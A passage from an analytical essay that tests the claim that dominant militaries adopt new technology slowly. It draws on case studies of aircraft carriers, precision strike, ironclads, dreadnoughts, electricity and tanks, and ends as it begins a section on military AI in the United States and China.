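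Later challengers were even slower. The Soviet Union never succeeded with carriers. A Chinese company bought an unfinished Soviet carrier in 1998, but China did not put it into service until 2012, and its first carrier with catapults, the Fujian, entered service only in 2025. Neither country had a dominant carrier fleet to protect, so dominance cannot explain the delay. Cost, organizational capital, and the appeal of anti-carrier weapons probably explain much of it.

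### The dominant navy becomes a fast follower

By the end of the Second World War the US Navy had 17 new large carriers and dozens of smaller ones. Yet the Royal Navy came up with the three inventions that made it practical to fly modern jets from ships. *The Development of the Angled-Deck Aircraft Carrier* (Hone, Friedman and Mandeles, 2011) examines why the inventions came from Britain and how they reached the United States so quickly.

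Early jets were badly suited to carriers. They landed faster than propeller aircraft, and pilots had to keep the engine running as they touched down. They also accelerated slowly, so they needed help to take off. A committee of senior British officers recognized these problems in the winter of 1944–45 and referred them to engineers at the Royal Aircraft Establishment in Farnborough.

The engineers' first solution was to remove the jets' wheels, which would save the weight of the landing gear. A jet would land on its belly on a rubber carpet stretched over inflated tubes. The first piloted landing, in December 1947, nearly killed the test pilot Eric Brown, but he later made dozens of successful landings on land and also succeeded at sea. The scheme failed because the rubber deck left too little space to line up aircraft for take-off. Captain Dennis Cambell proposed a simpler idea in August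 1951, at a meeting he chaired to look for a deck that could handle jets with or without wheels.

Cambell's idea was the angled deck. On existing carriers, aircraft landed straight along the ship, towards any others parked at the front. Cambell turned the landing area several degrees to the left, so that it ended over open water. A pilot who missed the wires could now accelerate, take off and try again, even with aircraft parked at the front. British pilots had been able to do this on the clear decks of the 1920s, but American pilots had lost the option when Reeves introduced the deck park.

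The steam catapult launched aircraft that could not reach flying speed on their own. Steam drove a piston along a tube, and a hook on the piston stuck up through a slot in the top of the tube to pull the aircraft. The hard part was sealing the slot behind the moving piston so that steam did not escape. American engineers had been working on a similar catapult that used explosive gas, but they could not generate the gas safely or make the seal work.

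Lieutenant Commander Nick Goodhart devised a guide for landing. A light at the back of the ship shone into a mirror beside the landing area, and a mechanism kept the mirror steady as the ship moved. An approaching pilot saw a ball of light in the mirror. If the pilot kept the ball in the middle, the aircraft came down at the correct angle.

The US Navy had the money and talent to invent all three, but its leaders were busy trying to show that carriers could launch nuclear bombers, so that the new US Air Force would not take over the whole nuclear mission. Their first such bomber weighed more than 52,000 pounds loaded, and getting it off a deck absorbed much of their attention. Engineers at Farnborough were meanwhile rethinking how a carrier should work with jets, while the US Navy was still trying to fit a larger aircraft to the existing concept.

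The navy had also lost some of the institutions that helped it between the wars. *Innovation in Carrier Aviation*, a longer study by Hone, Friedman and Mandeles (2011), reports that the Bureau of Aeronautics had given up most of its role in policy by 1946. The Naval War College in Newport was no longer the main source of new tactics, and the General Board, where senior officers had once argued over ship designs, had lost its standing. No single forum remained for discussing everything that jets would change. Hone, Friedman and Mandeles also allow for chance, since Britain happened to have the right people in the right jobs.

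The US Navy adopted the British ideas in much less time than it had taken to invent them. Cambell described the angled deck to visiting American officers in September 1951, and Brown took details of it to the navy's test centre in Maryland around the same time. Accounts differ on which contact mattered more. One American pilot recalled that Brown's proposal won little support at first because an angle of four degrees would have left too little room for parked aircraft, and that interest grew when the angle increased to eight. In spring 1952 the navy painted an angled landing area on the straight deck of the USS Midway for preliminary tests. By January 1953, 17 months after Cambell's meeting, it was testing a converted carrier, the Antietam, at sea.

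The catapult met more opposition. The Bureau of Aeronautics ranked it behind two of its own designs, and the bureau's engineers doubted that the catapult could withstand the steam pressure on American ships, 600 pounds per square inch compared with 350 in the British trials. Rear Admiral Apollo Soucek, then at the US embassy in London, persuaded the navy to pay for the British trials ship HMS Perseus to cross the Atlantic and demonstrate it. The tests in early 1952 went so well that the head of the navy forced the bureau to adopt the catapult. The mirror spread through an exchange programme, in which an American test pilot tried it in Britain in 1953 and sent home enthusiastic reports. In October 1955 the US Navy commissioned the Forrestal, a carrier that combined all three inventions, although its designers had originally given it a straight deck.

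Close ties between the two navies made this speed possible. Between the wars they hid technical advances from each other, and British carriers adopted the deck park only during the Second World War, well over a decade after Reeves's trials. During that war, the United States trained many British naval pilots and supplied most of their aircraft. In one British carrier raid on Sumatra in January 1945, 112 of the 124 aircraft were American-made. The officers who exchanged ideas in 1951 often knew one another and already worked in similar ways.

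The US Navy also accepted the inventions more easily than it had accepted carriers. As sustaining innovations, they posed no threat to the admirals in charge, so their quick adoption by a rich, dominant navy fits Horowitz's theory. The catapult met the strongest resistance, from engineers who had spent years on their own designs.

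## Precision strike: how the strongest military led and others followed slowly

Precision strike means using linked sensors, commanders and launchers to find distant targets and hit them with guided weapons. Like carrier warfare, it was expensive and required armed forces to reorganize, but this time the world's strongest military adopted it first and led for more than twenty years.

Soviet writers called the whole system a reconnaissance-strike complex. *The Evolution of Precision Strike* (Watts, 2013) divides it into wide-area sensors, guided munitions, and a command network that connects the two quickly enough to hit a target before it moves. Barry Watts, a former US Air Force officer and Pentagon official, considers the network the hardest part to build.

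A military can use guided bombs without such a network. On the first night of the 1991 Gulf War, an American F-117 stealth aircraft hit a telephone exchange in Baghdad with one laser-guided bomb. Intelligence staff had already identified the building, planners had assigned the aircraft, and the pilot found the target with an infrared sensor and guided the bomb to it. Watts points out that American bombers had followed essentially the same process against Germany and Japan. The laser-guided bomb was far more accurate than theirs, but the strike still didn't depend on finding a target quickly.

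A moving ship is much harder to hit than a fixed target. China's DF-21D ballistic missile, designed to strike aircraft carriers, takes about ten minutes to fly 1,000 nautical miles. In that time a carrier at 30 knots can travel five nautical miles in any direction, so it could be anywhere in an area of 79 square nautical miles. China's long-range radars can detect the ship but can't locate it precisely enough to aim the missile. Satellites would have to supply corrections during the flight, and without them a country with hundreds of these missiles could still miss every carrier.

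### Soviet theory and American weapons

The US Air Force used nearly 10,500 laser-guided bombs in the last year of the Vietnam War, and about half were direct hits. In the Second World War, fewer than 20 percent of bombs fell within 1,000 feet of their targets, according to *Stealth and Scale* (Horowitz and Schwartz, 2024). A Pentagon planning study concluded in 1975 that conventional weapons this accurate could replace nuclear ones in many circumstances. The idea was attractive in Europe, where Soviet forces outnumbered NATO's and the alliance might have had to use nuclear weapons early in a war.

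In 1978 DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, began a programme called Assault Breaker to attack Soviet tanks far behind the front. An airborne radar would detect the moving vehicles, and a missile would then fly to the area and release small guided munitions to hit them, all within minutes. By December 1982, tests in New Mexico had shown the idea was feasible. As Brimley (2015) told the US Senate, American research spending in the same period also produced stealth aircraft and the Global Positioning System (GPS).

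Andrew Marshall, who ran the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, recalled in his foreword to Krepinevich's *The Military-Technical Revolution* (2002) that Soviet officers thought harder about the consequences of precision weapons than the Americans who were building them. In the early 1980s, Soviet theorists predicted that these weapons would reach ten times deeper than Second World War weapons and destroy their targets with 60 to 90 percent of single shots. Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, the chief of the Soviet General Staff, wrote in 1984 that new conventional weapons would come closer to weapons of mass destruction in effectiveness. Marshall's office noticed how worried the Soviets were and concluded that further American investment would be useful partly because it would worry them more.

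The Soviet Union understood the idea of precision strike but never mastered the system. It was up to a decade behind the United States in digital computers, which the system needed, and its economy was failing. Mikhail Gorbachev chose to withdraw from the competition and try to rebuild the economy.

The Gulf War seemed to prove the Soviet theorists right. F-117s flew 2 percent of the sorties but struck 40 percent of the strategic targets, and the American-led coalition routed a large Iraqi army with fewer than 200 American deaths. Yet Watts (2011) reports in *The Maturing Revolution in Military Affairs* that about 92 percent of the munitions in the air campaign were unguided. The network also failed its hardest test, which was to destroy the mobile launchers that Iraqi crews used to fire modified Scud missiles. American aircrews destroyed virtually none of them, even when they were close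 enough to see a missile go up. Watts concludes that the United States had most of the parts of a reconnaissance-strike complex in 1991 but had not yet joined them together.

### The rivals that did not appear

In his 1992 assessment for Marshall's office, Krepinevich wrote that the United States might extend its near monopoly for a while but that keeping it over the long run "would seem impractical". Japan and Germany already had the technology and money to compete, and he thought France, Russia and China might join them within twenty years. In its war games in the 1990s, the Pentagon commonly assumed that both sides would have long-range strike systems. Waltz's theory of imitation would also have predicted rapid spread, since every government had seen in the Gulf War what the weapons could do.

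The American military meanwhile kept adopting precision weapons, and about 65 percent of the munitions in its air campaign during the 2003 invasion of Iraq were guided. Ten years later, Watts still described long-range precision strike as "a virtual monopoly of the U.S. military". In *Weapons*, Mahnken (2011) expected this advantage to erode as other countries and armed groups acquired precision weapons and found ways to counter them.

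Watts argues that precision strike spread slowly partly because other countries needed it less. The United States fights far from home and has commitments around the world, while most countries worry about their neighbours. Russia probably had the technical ability to build long-range systems, but after the Cold War it lacked the money, and its wars in Chechnya and Georgia did not require them. Britain and France also had the ability but were unwilling to pay for them. China's main concern was Taiwan, which is close enough for short-range missiles. In 2012 the Pentagon estimated that China had at least 1,000 of those but no more than 100 longer-range DF-21s.

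Complexity also slowed other countries, because sensors, satellite navigation, communications and weapons all have to work together while an enemy tries to disrupt them. Even the United States needed years of practice in war. After 2001, American special operations forces eventually built a network that could find and strike individual terrorist leaders in near-real time because they were hunting such people constantly, and few other militaries had a comparable reason to learn.

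After the failure against the Scuds, the US Air Force tried to get around part of this problem by working with DARPA on LOCAAS, a small robotic aircraft that would search up to 100 square kilometres, recognize a target with a laser sensor and crash into it. The Air Force decided not to produce it because of qualms about giving up real-time human oversight. Watts wondered whether America's adversaries would have the same qualms.

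Cost was the remaining obstacle. A Tomahawk cruise missile cost about $1.45 million, including development, while a kit that turned an ordinary bomb into a GPS-guided one cost about $27,000. The United States therefore relied on cheap guided bombs, and long-range cruise missiles made up only 3 percent of the guided weapons it used in four air campaigns from 1991 to 2003. But aircraft must get close to the target to drop these bombs, and the United States had about 2,600 fighters and attack aircraft to carry them. Even so, it had used about half its stock of GPS kits by the ninth week of the Afghan campaign in 2001.

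Horowitz's theory attributes slow adoption to cost and complexity, but militaries may also adopt slowly because they have little need for a technology. Britain may have had little need for a global strike network, so its failure to build one does not show that its military was too rigid to do so.

### Why a strong rival can discourage imitation

Horowitz and Schwartz (2025), in *To compete or strategically retreat?*, offer a further explanation, based on the strength of a state's rivals. They argue that states acquire more advanced weapons as their rivals become more capable, but only up to a point, after which stronger rivals lead a state to compete less. Earlier researchers mostly assumed that stronger rivals lead a state to acquire more.

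A state with weak rivals has little reason to spend heavily on precision strike. A state with a moderately capable rival could use the same spending to catch up or pull ahead. A state with a far more advanced rival might spend for decades and still be behind, so it may get more security from alternatives such as mines, militias or nuclear weapons.

To test this, Horowitz and Schwartz compiled data from 1980 to 2017 on states' capabilities in eight areas: ballistic missiles, cruise missiles, bombers, fighter aircraft, submarines, satellites, precision-guided munitions, and intelligence and surveillance systems. They scored each state's systems on quality rather than quantity, using features such as range, payload and speed. States with moderately capable rivals had more than double the capabilities of states whose rivals were very weak or very strong. The pattern held with broader and narrower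 measures of the reconnaissance-strike complex, and with other measures of military sophistication.

Some officials have described this kind of deterrence directly. Stephen Cambone, a senior Pentagon official and adviser to Donald Rumsfeld, wanted potential adversaries to understand that competing with American strengths was hopeless: "So don't bother going down that course." Mohammad Ali Jafari, who commanded Iran's Revolutionary Guards from 2007 to 2019, said that Iran had chosen asymmetric warfare because its enemy had better technology. Jafari's account fits the theory, but a commander whose country simply could not afford to compete might say the same. If the theory is right, a dominant military also has a reason to keep investing when it is far ahead, because a smaller lead might tempt rivals to compete.

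The data cannot show that strong rivals cause states to hold back, because rivals are not assigned at random. Some states that faced the United States, such as Iran and North Korea, were under sanctions and would have struggled to buy advanced fighters whoever their enemies were. Causation can also run the other way, since when two neighbours arm against each other, each becomes moderately strong partly in response to the other's purchases.

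The scores also measure the parts of the complex better than they measure the network. A state could do well in all eight areas and still be unable to hit a moving ship. And China, the most important rival of the United States, has spent heavily on advanced weapons instead of giving up. This one exception does not refute a pattern across many countries, but it matters a lot for predicting how the strongest challenger will behave.

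### Cheaper counters and "precise mass"

China began by looking for weaknesses in the American system. Most American aircraft have short ranges, so China built missiles to threaten the bases and carriers they fly from. It roughly doubled the length of the tunnels that protect its own missiles, to about 5,000 kilometres. In 2007 it destroyed one of its old weather satellites in a test, showing that it could attack the satellites that American targeting depends on. An interview in Strategic Studies Quarterly calls this approach "system destruction warfare", because it aims to disable the enemy's network.

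Other countries looked to nuclear weapons. According to Watts, Russia planned to use a few low-yield nuclear weapons to end a conventional war it was losing, and Pakistan was developing low-yield weapons to offset India's larger army. A lead in conventional weapons can therefore make a war more dangerous for the country that holds it.

China built much of the complex itself, but this took about a generation from the Gulf War. In 2011 one of its top generals said the DF-21D was still in the research stage. By 2026 China had fielded at least six modern types of anti-ship missile, and Horowitz (2026), in *The Navy Needs Precise Mass and Here Is How to Get There*, described American carriers as "profoundly vulnerable".

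Short-range guided weapons spread faster, as Watts had expected in 2013. He described a guidance kit costing less than $3,000 that screws into the nose of an ordinary artillery shell. At a range of 30 kilometres, half of unguided shells land within 260 metres of the target, and the kit cuts that distance to about 30 metres. Such weapons don't need an elaborate network to hit a stationary target. Hammes (2020) argued in *Key Technologies and the Revolution of Small, Smart, and Cheap* that small, cheap weapons on land, at sea and in the air would challenge the few expensive systems that leading militaries own.

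Horowitz calls the result "precise mass". Militaries used to choose between a few accurate weapons and many inaccurate ones. Commercial manufacturing, better autonomy and the spread of guidance technology now let them field many accurate ones. Ukraine, for example, could build four million drones a year by late 2024, and the Houthis, an armed group in Yemen, have used Iranian drones to attack shipping in the Red Sea.

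In the Council on Foreign Relations interview *The New Weapons of War, With Michael Horowitz*, Horowitz said the Houthis' drones cost $20,000 to $50,000 each and the American missiles that shot them down cost $2 million each. If a drone costs $50,000 and one in ten gets through, the attacker pays $500,000 per hit, about a third of Watts's price for one Tomahawk. A defender who fires one missile at each of the other nine drones pays $18 million. A Tomahawk is a much better weapon, so the hits are not equal, but the defender will still run out of missiles or money first.

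By Watts's definition, many of these drones are short-range weapons no matter how far they fly, because they head for a fixed point chosen in advance. Cheap commercial parts have made accurate weapons widely available, but networks that can find and hit moving targets across an ocean are still rare.

### A dominant military that adopted first

Precision strike is strong evidence against the claim that dominant militaries adopt slowly. After 1991 no other country came close to matching American conventional power, yet the United States kept expanding its use of guided weapons, while most challengers chose cheaper ways to counter them or did without.

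The earlier history is less clear. In Central Europe in the 1970s, the Soviet Union had the larger conventional forces, and the United States turned to precision weapons to offset them, as a challenger would. The Soviets had the most to lose, because they had spent a decade building up the tanks and aircraft these weapons would destroy. But they recognized the danger early, so their weak computers and failing economy are a better explanation than complacency for their failure to keep up.

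Guided bombs were also easy for the US Air Force to accept, because the same pilots dropped them from the same kinds of aircraft. Marshall doubted that the American military had really changed. He compared its progress with the years between the world wars, when armed forces developed carrier aviation and tank warfare. In 1993 he thought the military was "perhaps in 1922", and in 2008 he said it was still "not at 1930". At a workshop the following year, some participants objected that most American munitions were now guided, and one thought the military had already reached the equivalent of the early 1960s. Marshall replied that the military had mainly used guided weapons to improve familiar methods against weak opponents.

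Marshall's critics were right about routine use, but most of the reorganization had yet to happen, as he said. Exceptions included the special operations forces' network and the career ratings the Air Force created for drone crews. But Watts, too, found in 2013 that the services had mostly added precision strike to their existing concepts and organizations.

Cheap drones are harder for the services to adopt, since they compete for money with crewed aircraft and large ships. In the 2026 war with Iran, American forces used up several years' worth of Tomahawks. They also fielded what Horowitz calls the American military's first precise-mass system, a copy of Iran's Shahed-136 attack drone. Horowitz wants the US Navy to buy many more such weapons, along with small uncrewed warships, and considers the Navy's attachment to large ships the main obstacle.

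## Ironclads, dreadnoughts, tanks and electricity: does dominance slow adoption?

Dominant militaries have differed in how quickly they adopt new technology. The Royal Navy fell behind with carriers, while the US military led with precision strike. Armoured ships, submarines and tanks provide further tests, as does electricity, which may resemble AI more than any weapon does.

### Ironclads: a leader that could afford to wait

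In March 1858 France ordered three ironclads of the Gloire class, wooden steam warships covered in iron plates. Britain, whose policy was to keep a fleet as strong as the next two navies combined, had a similar design ready that month but did not build it. *Politics, Technology and Policy-Making, 1859-1865* (Lambert, 1998) argues that Britain deliberately let France go first. Britain had a much larger shipbuilding industry and could expect to outbuild France whenever it needed to, so it had no interest in starting a race.

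France had more use for early ironclads than Britain did. Emperor Napoleon III wanted to pressure Britain into supporting his plans to redraw Europe's borders, and armoured steamships could threaten British dockyards and withstand the guns defending them. France also needed its fleet mainly in European waters, whereas Britain needed ships that could cross oceans, and the first ironclads did that badly.

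Britain ordered its first seagoing ironclad, HMS Warrior, in May 1859. In February 1861 its naval attaché in Paris confirmed that France had ordered ten more, and the admirals on the navy's governing board warned that France might control the Channel by the following spring. The Duke of Somerset, the minister in charge, waited about three months before approving most of the response, which was to convert five half-built wooden battleships into ironclads. The first, Royal Oak, was ready in 1863, two years before any of the ten French ships. In September 1861 Britain also ordered three very large iron-hulled ships, and by 1864 it was clearly superior.

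The delay also gave British engineers time to improve their guns and armour. By the end of 1863 the existing French guns were useless against armour, while a new British gun could pierce any French ironclad. The extra cost was modest, since Britain ordered about four ironclads a year for roughly £1 million, and the wooden ships they replaced would have cost at least £600,000.

Overy (2024), in *Military Innovation on the Global Stage*, describes "catch-up" as having been central to military affairs for millennia. In this case the leader had to catch up, and it had the money and shipyards to do so quickly.

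Howard Fuller's *Seagoing purposes indispensable to the defence of this country* (2003) is more critical of the British response. Warrior had no armour at its bow and stern, and Lord Palmerston, the prime minister, called it "a fine yacht, but not an efficient Ship of War". A later design, the Valiant, still left 65 feet of the waterline unprotected. The Achilles, an improved Warrior, took so long to build that its armour was out of date when it was finished.

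Some of the delay was also involuntary. The Admiralty wanted to test Warrior at sea before ordering many more iron ships, but the builders missed three promised dates in 1860 and finished the ship in October 1861. No war came in the meantime, so nobody knows how much the delay might have harmed Britain in one. Britain's industry gave it time to recover from mistakes, an advantage of dominance that the popular claim leaves out.

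### HMS Dreadnought: making one's own fleet obsolete

HMS Dreadnought entered service in December 1906. It carried ten 12-inch guns when most battleships had four heavy guns, and its steam turbines made it faster than any of them. People soon called all older battleships "pre-dreadnoughts". Britain had more of these than any other country, so by building Dreadnought it greatly reduced the value of its own lead. Critics complained that Germany could now compete from a nearly equal start.

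Admiral John Fisher, the head of the navy, had good reasons to go ahead with Dreadnought. The US Congress had approved two battleships with a similar arrangement of guns in 1905, and Japan was working on its own, so Britain's older ships were going to lose value anyway. British yards were also fast. They finished it in little more than a year, while the first German equivalent entered service in 1909 and the first American one in 1910. When war began in 1914, Britain had roughly three dreadnoughts for every two German ones.

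Dreadnought also left naval officers' careers intact. It was a better battleship, but the same kind of officer commanded it, and it fought in the same line of battle. In Horowitz's terms it was a sustaining innovation, even though it made a whole fleet obsolete. Carriers later threatened the standing of battleship officers, and the Royal Navy handled them much less well. Obsolete equipment may slow adoption less than threatened careers do, at least in a country rich enough to replace its ships.

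### Electricity: a technology that came through civilian industry

Dreadnoughts could shoot accurately at long range partly because electrical range finders and communications let officers direct the guns from a central position. *Engines of power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2023) treats this as one of many ways electricity changed warfare, and uses electricity to study how general-purpose technologies affect military power.

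Economists usually define a general-purpose technology as one that can keep improving for a long time, has a wide range of uses and depends on changes in other technologies. Aircraft engines improved enormously but have too few uses to qualify. Electricity qualifies, and factories needed new machine tools and layouts before they got its full benefit.

Ding and Dafoe argue that such technologies reach militaries mainly through civilian industry. Because most of the uses are civilian, companies make most of the improvements and employ most of the experts. A military then has to get its engineers, equipment and technical standards from those companies. A small team of specialists may be enough for one weapon, but using the technology in every branch of the armed forces takes many more skilled people.

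Before 1898, the US Army preferred direct current for electrifying its coastal forts, while civilian industry was moving to alternating current. Maintaining separate power systems became so expensive that the Army eventually accepted the civilian standard. It also struggled to keep its electricians. In the years before the First World War, an electrician-sergeant earned about $40 a month, while a civilian with similar skills earned about $100.

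Few people foresaw what electricity would do for armed forces. In 1911 an American magazine imagined that by 1950 invisible currents would blow up ammunition stores from a distance. The applications that mattered were less dramatic, such as searchlights, telephones, radio and the electric firing of guns. During the First World War, British radio intelligence tracked German submarines, and many observers considered it the most important factor in their defeat.

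Electricity also added to military power indirectly. Electric motors let factories power each machine separately and rearrange their production lines, which made mass production easier. In the Second World War, American industry built over 250,000 aircraft, more than Britain and Germany combined.

These effects took decades. American factories did not electrify widely until the 1920s, about forty years after the major inventions. Heinrich Hertz demonstrated radio waves in 1888, and the British fleet had radio sets by 1900, but its global network was still patchy in 1914. The US Navy could have begun using radio in 1899 but took 15 years to integrate it fully, because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority aboard ship.

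#### Britain, Russia and the submarine comparison

To test their theory, Ding and Dafoe compared Britain with Russia, both major powers before the First World War. Britain produced far more electricity per person, and Russia did not reach Britain's 1910 level until 1930. The British armed forces used civilian electrical engineers for signals intelligence and had effective military radio, while the Russian army went to war with very little communications equipment.

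At the Battle of Tannenberg in August 1914, one of the two main Russian armies had 25 telephones and a handful of Morse machines. The Russians also lacked the skills to encrypt their messages properly, so the Germans learned their marching orders in detail. These weaknesses helped the Germans capture about 100,000 Russian soldiers.

Russia's military had paid for electrical research, trained scientists and subsidized companies. Its electric mines were good enough that Japan sent a delegation to study them in 1877, and in 1904 its forces jammed Japanese radio, the first use of electronic warfare in combat. But these were isolated successes. Russia had no leading electrical companies and imported important parts such as high-voltage transformers. When the war cut off those imports, its own industry could not replace them.

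Russia was poorer than Britain, so its weak electrical industry might not have been why its military lagged in adopting electricity. Ding and Dafoe therefore looked at submarines, which appeared in the same period but were not a general-purpose technology. If poverty or rigid commanders explained the gap in electricity, Russia should have been just as far behind in submarines. But it had 18 diesel-electric submarines before the war and launched the world's first submarine minelayer in 1912. Its Bars-class submarines sank eight merchant ships in the Baltic in 1916 and 1917, while British submarines sank 15 there.

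The comparison is clever but has two weaknesses. The army failed at Tannenberg, while the navy ran the submarines, so differences between the two services could explain part of the result. Russian submarines also depended on German diesel-electric engines, so electrical weakness affected both cases. Ding and Dafoe mention this in a footnote and acknowledge the limits of studying a single technology.

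Another difficulty is that the US Navy took 15 years to adopt radio because its own officers opposed it, even though American companies and universities were investing huge sums in electricity. A strong civilian industry may be necessary for a military to make full use of such a technology, but it is not enough.

#### Why AI might reinforce existing leads

Horowitz suggested in 2018 that commercial AI would spread quickly and narrow the gaps between militaries. Ding and Dafoe reply that a military with one electric generator has not electrified. By the same reasoning, access to a good AI model is weak evidence that a military can use AI throughout its work. They expect a military's advantage to depend more on access to many ordinary AI engineers, who adapt general models to particular tasks, than on star researchers. If the strongest militaries have better access to such engineers than their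 challengers, AI will reinforce existing leads.

The prediction depends on the link between industry and the military. A country could have the world's best AI companies and gain little militarily if its armed forces cannot hire the companies' engineers, buy their products or accept their technical standards. Under this theory, rich, industrial countries therefore have an advantage, and they are often dominant, but their dominance does not itself help them adopt.

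Their timetable is less convincing. They suggest that if AI follows electricity's pace, counting from the deep learning breakthroughs of the early 2010s, it might not transform militaries until around the 2050s. But they also cite evidence that the wait has shortened with each general-purpose technology. Software needs far less new infrastructure than electricity did because people can use it on computers they already have, as the rapid uptake of GenAI.mil at the Pentagon shows. Still, routine use can arrive decades before a military reorganizes, as it did with radio. *On optimism about new military technologies*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, reports that American planners tend to overestimate the short-term effects of new technology and underestimate the long-term ones.

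### Tanks: when innovation makes an army worse

British troops first used tanks in battle in 1916. These early tanks were slow and unreliable, and according to Murray (1996), in *Armored warfare*, their designers built them only to cross the ground between the trenches and break into enemy defences. Germany had few tanks during the war, and the peace treaty of 1919 banned it from having any. Yet in 1940 German armoured divisions helped defeat France in six weeks.

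For decades the usual explanation was that conservative British generals had ignored a few visionaries. One of those visionaries, the military writer Basil Liddell Hart, did much to spread this account. Since the 1980s historians have found that the interwar British Army favoured mechanization. In *Dangerous Changes*, Kuo (2022) argues that the army adopted new ideas too eagerly and fought worse as a result.

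By 1918 the British Army had learned to attack with infantry, artillery and tanks together. Artillery suppressed the enemy's guns, tanks helped the infantry forward, and the infantry took and held the ground. Liddell Hart and a group of tank officers believed that fast tanks could do most of this alone by driving around the enemy's defences and attacking the headquarters behind them.

#### An army with too much to do

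Kuo attributes the army's enthusiasm to overstretch. After the First World War the British Empire grew from about a fifth of the world's land to a quarter, while the army shrank from 3.5 million men to 350,000 in two years. From 1919 the government told the armed forces to assume no major war for ten years. The Treasury cut defence spending to 20 percent below its 1913–14 level, after inflation. Tank advocates promised that a small mechanized force could fight a European war, police the empire and even control riots for less money.

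An army in this position has strong reasons to believe such promises. It also has to pay for the new force by cutting the old one, often before it knows whether the new one works. Kuo expects innovation to be most dangerous when commitments are growing while resources are shrinking. When only one of these is true, an army can usually experiment for longer and keep more of what it already does well.

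The British Army did test mechanized forces, and the results were poor. In 1927 it tested the world's first fully mechanized combat brigade against an infantry division and horsed cavalry. The infantry marched overnight and reached the objective first. The next year the two sides fought to a stalemate. In 1934 an infantry division defeated a mobile force built around a tank brigade by sending motorized units behind it and blocking its retreat with mines and anti-tank guns. Liddell Hart complained that the umpires had allowed the defenders too many anti-tank guns because the flags representing them were "cheap to provide and easy to wave". Tank officers blamed the 1934 defeat on the commander.

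The British army went ahead anyway. Its last armoured division before the war had one infantry battalion, and its armoured divisions later needed four. The German army had practised with dummy tanks and added real ones to the methods it had developed in 1918. It trained tanks, infantry, artillery and engineers to work together, and it relied mainly on anti-tank guns to destroy enemy tanks.

#### The war in the desert

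The two approaches met in North Africa between February 1941 and November 1942. The British had more infantry, tanks and artillery at the start of almost every battle, and the open desert seemed ideal for fast tanks. But the German commander, Erwin Rommel, drew British tanks towards hidden anti-tank guns. The British had usually left behind the infantry needed to locate those guns and the artillery needed to suppress them, and their tanks charged repeatedly with terrible losses.

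Results improved in the second half of 1942, when the British returned to older methods. At Alam Halfa in August, their tanks and anti-tank guns held fire behind a ridge until the Germans were within 300 yards, and more than 100 field guns then joined the firing. Before the Second Battle of El Alamein in October, General Bernard Montgomery spent almost two months retraining his forces to attack much as they had in 1918. The opening barrage destroyed up to half of the enemy's anti-tank guns. The army won the battle with 13,110 casualties, close to the 13,000 Montgomery had told his medical services to expect.

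Kuo makes a strong case that fighting without infantry and artillery hurt the British, since commanders on both sides said so at the time. It is less clear how much of the recovery came from abandoning the idea, because the British also had a new commander, Montgomery, and better American tanks, while Rommel was short of fuel at the end of a long supply line. Kuo acknowledges that Britain is the only direct test of the theory in this comparison, because the theory does not predict that an army under less strain will innovate well. Kuo's dissertation, *Military Magic*, adds cases from the United States, including the Army's "pentomic" divisions of the 1950s, which it designed for nuclear battlefields and soon abandoned.

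According to the theory, leading powers often have worldwide commitments and tight budgets, which can push them to adopt a technology recklessly as well as slowly. The popular claim that dominance slows adoption is therefore too simple, and fast adoption is not always successful.

France fits the popular claim better than Britain does. It had the strongest army in Europe after 1918, built many good tanks and used a large share of them to support infantry at walking pace. Germany, the defeated challenger, used tanks more effectively. But German officers succeeded partly because they were cautious and rejected proposals for radical change that their own exercises and crises had discredited.

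### Seven cases side by side

In the table, "mastered" means that a military could use the technology effectively on a large scale. Several entries are judgement calls, especially in the last column, which describes the threat to a military's existing tasks and careers.

| Case | Dominant power | First to field | First to master | Approximate years | Cost | Disruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
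| Ironclads | Britain | France | Britain | 1858–1864 | High | Low to medium |
| Dreadnoughts | Britain | Britain | Britain | 1905–1914 | High | Low for careers, high for older ships |
| Electricity | Britain at sea | Varied by use | No single leader; Britain far ahead of Russia | 1870s–1940s | Spread across many uses, with much development paid for by industry | Varied by use |
| Submarines | Britain | France and the United States | Germany | 1900–1917 | Medium | High |
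| Tanks | France on land | Britain | Germany | 1916–1940 | High | High |
| Aircraft carriers | Britain and the United States | Britain | Japan and the United States | 1918–1944 | High | High |
| Precision strike | United States, with the Soviet Union a rival until 1991 | United States | United States | 1970s–2000s | High | Low for guided bombs, high for the full network |

The popular claim that dominance slows adoption holds up poorly as a general rule. Dominant powers were the first to master ironclads, dreadnoughts and precision strike, and they shared the lead in carriers. Challengers did better with tanks and with submarines, which Germany turned into a major weapon against merchant shipping. Both were highly disruptive, while most of the dominant powers' clearest successes were less so. This fits Horowitz's version of the claim, that a rich military can afford expensive technology but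 struggles to reorganize. Carriers are the main exception, because the US Navy mastered them despite its battleship admirals.

Seven cases cannot establish much, however. If the dominant power were as likely to come first in each case as all its challengers combined, it would come first in at least four of the seven half the time, so a score of four would mean nothing. But there are usually several challengers. If five major powers had equal chances, the dominant one would come first in four or more cases only about 3 percent of the time.

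The two calculations correspond to different claims. The chance that some challenger will beat the leader can be high even when each challenger is likely to lose. Germany's success with tanks is weak evidence of how Russia would do with electricity. The calculations also assume that the cases are independent, but Britain was a dominant power in five of them, so some of the pattern may reflect British shipyards and politics instead of dominance.

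Hindsight also affects the table. Anyone who rates tanks as highly disruptive today already knows that France and Britain struggled with them, which makes it tempting to fit the rating to the result. Which country appears to have succeeded also depends on the end date. In 1860 France appeared to be winning the ironclad race, and in 1918 Britain appeared to have mastered the carrier.

Famous failures probably make dominant militaries look slower than they are. Every military college studies the fall of France in 1940, but few people remember Britain's recovery in the 1860s, which ended without a battle. Challengers that bet on the wrong technology are also easy to forget, because everyone expected them to lose. Researchers have added another bias by studying mainly innovations that worked. The political scientist Stephen Rosen searched for clear cases of bad innovation in the US military and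 reported finding none, but the pentomic division looks like a good candidate.

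## AI in the United States and Chinese militaries

The United States has the world's strongest military and China is its main challenger, so the popular claim implies that China will adopt AI faster. This is hard to test because the two countries reveal different things. American officials publish user counts, and journalists closely followed a war in which US forces used AI heavily. Much of the public evidence about China consists of contracts and research papers, which show what its armed forces want and buy but not what their units do day to day.

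### The American strategy: seven projects and an order to copy them

On 9 January 2026, Pete Hegseth, the US secretary of war, ordered every part of the military to become "AI-first". His strategy for the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, describes military AI as a race and names seven "pace-setting projects".

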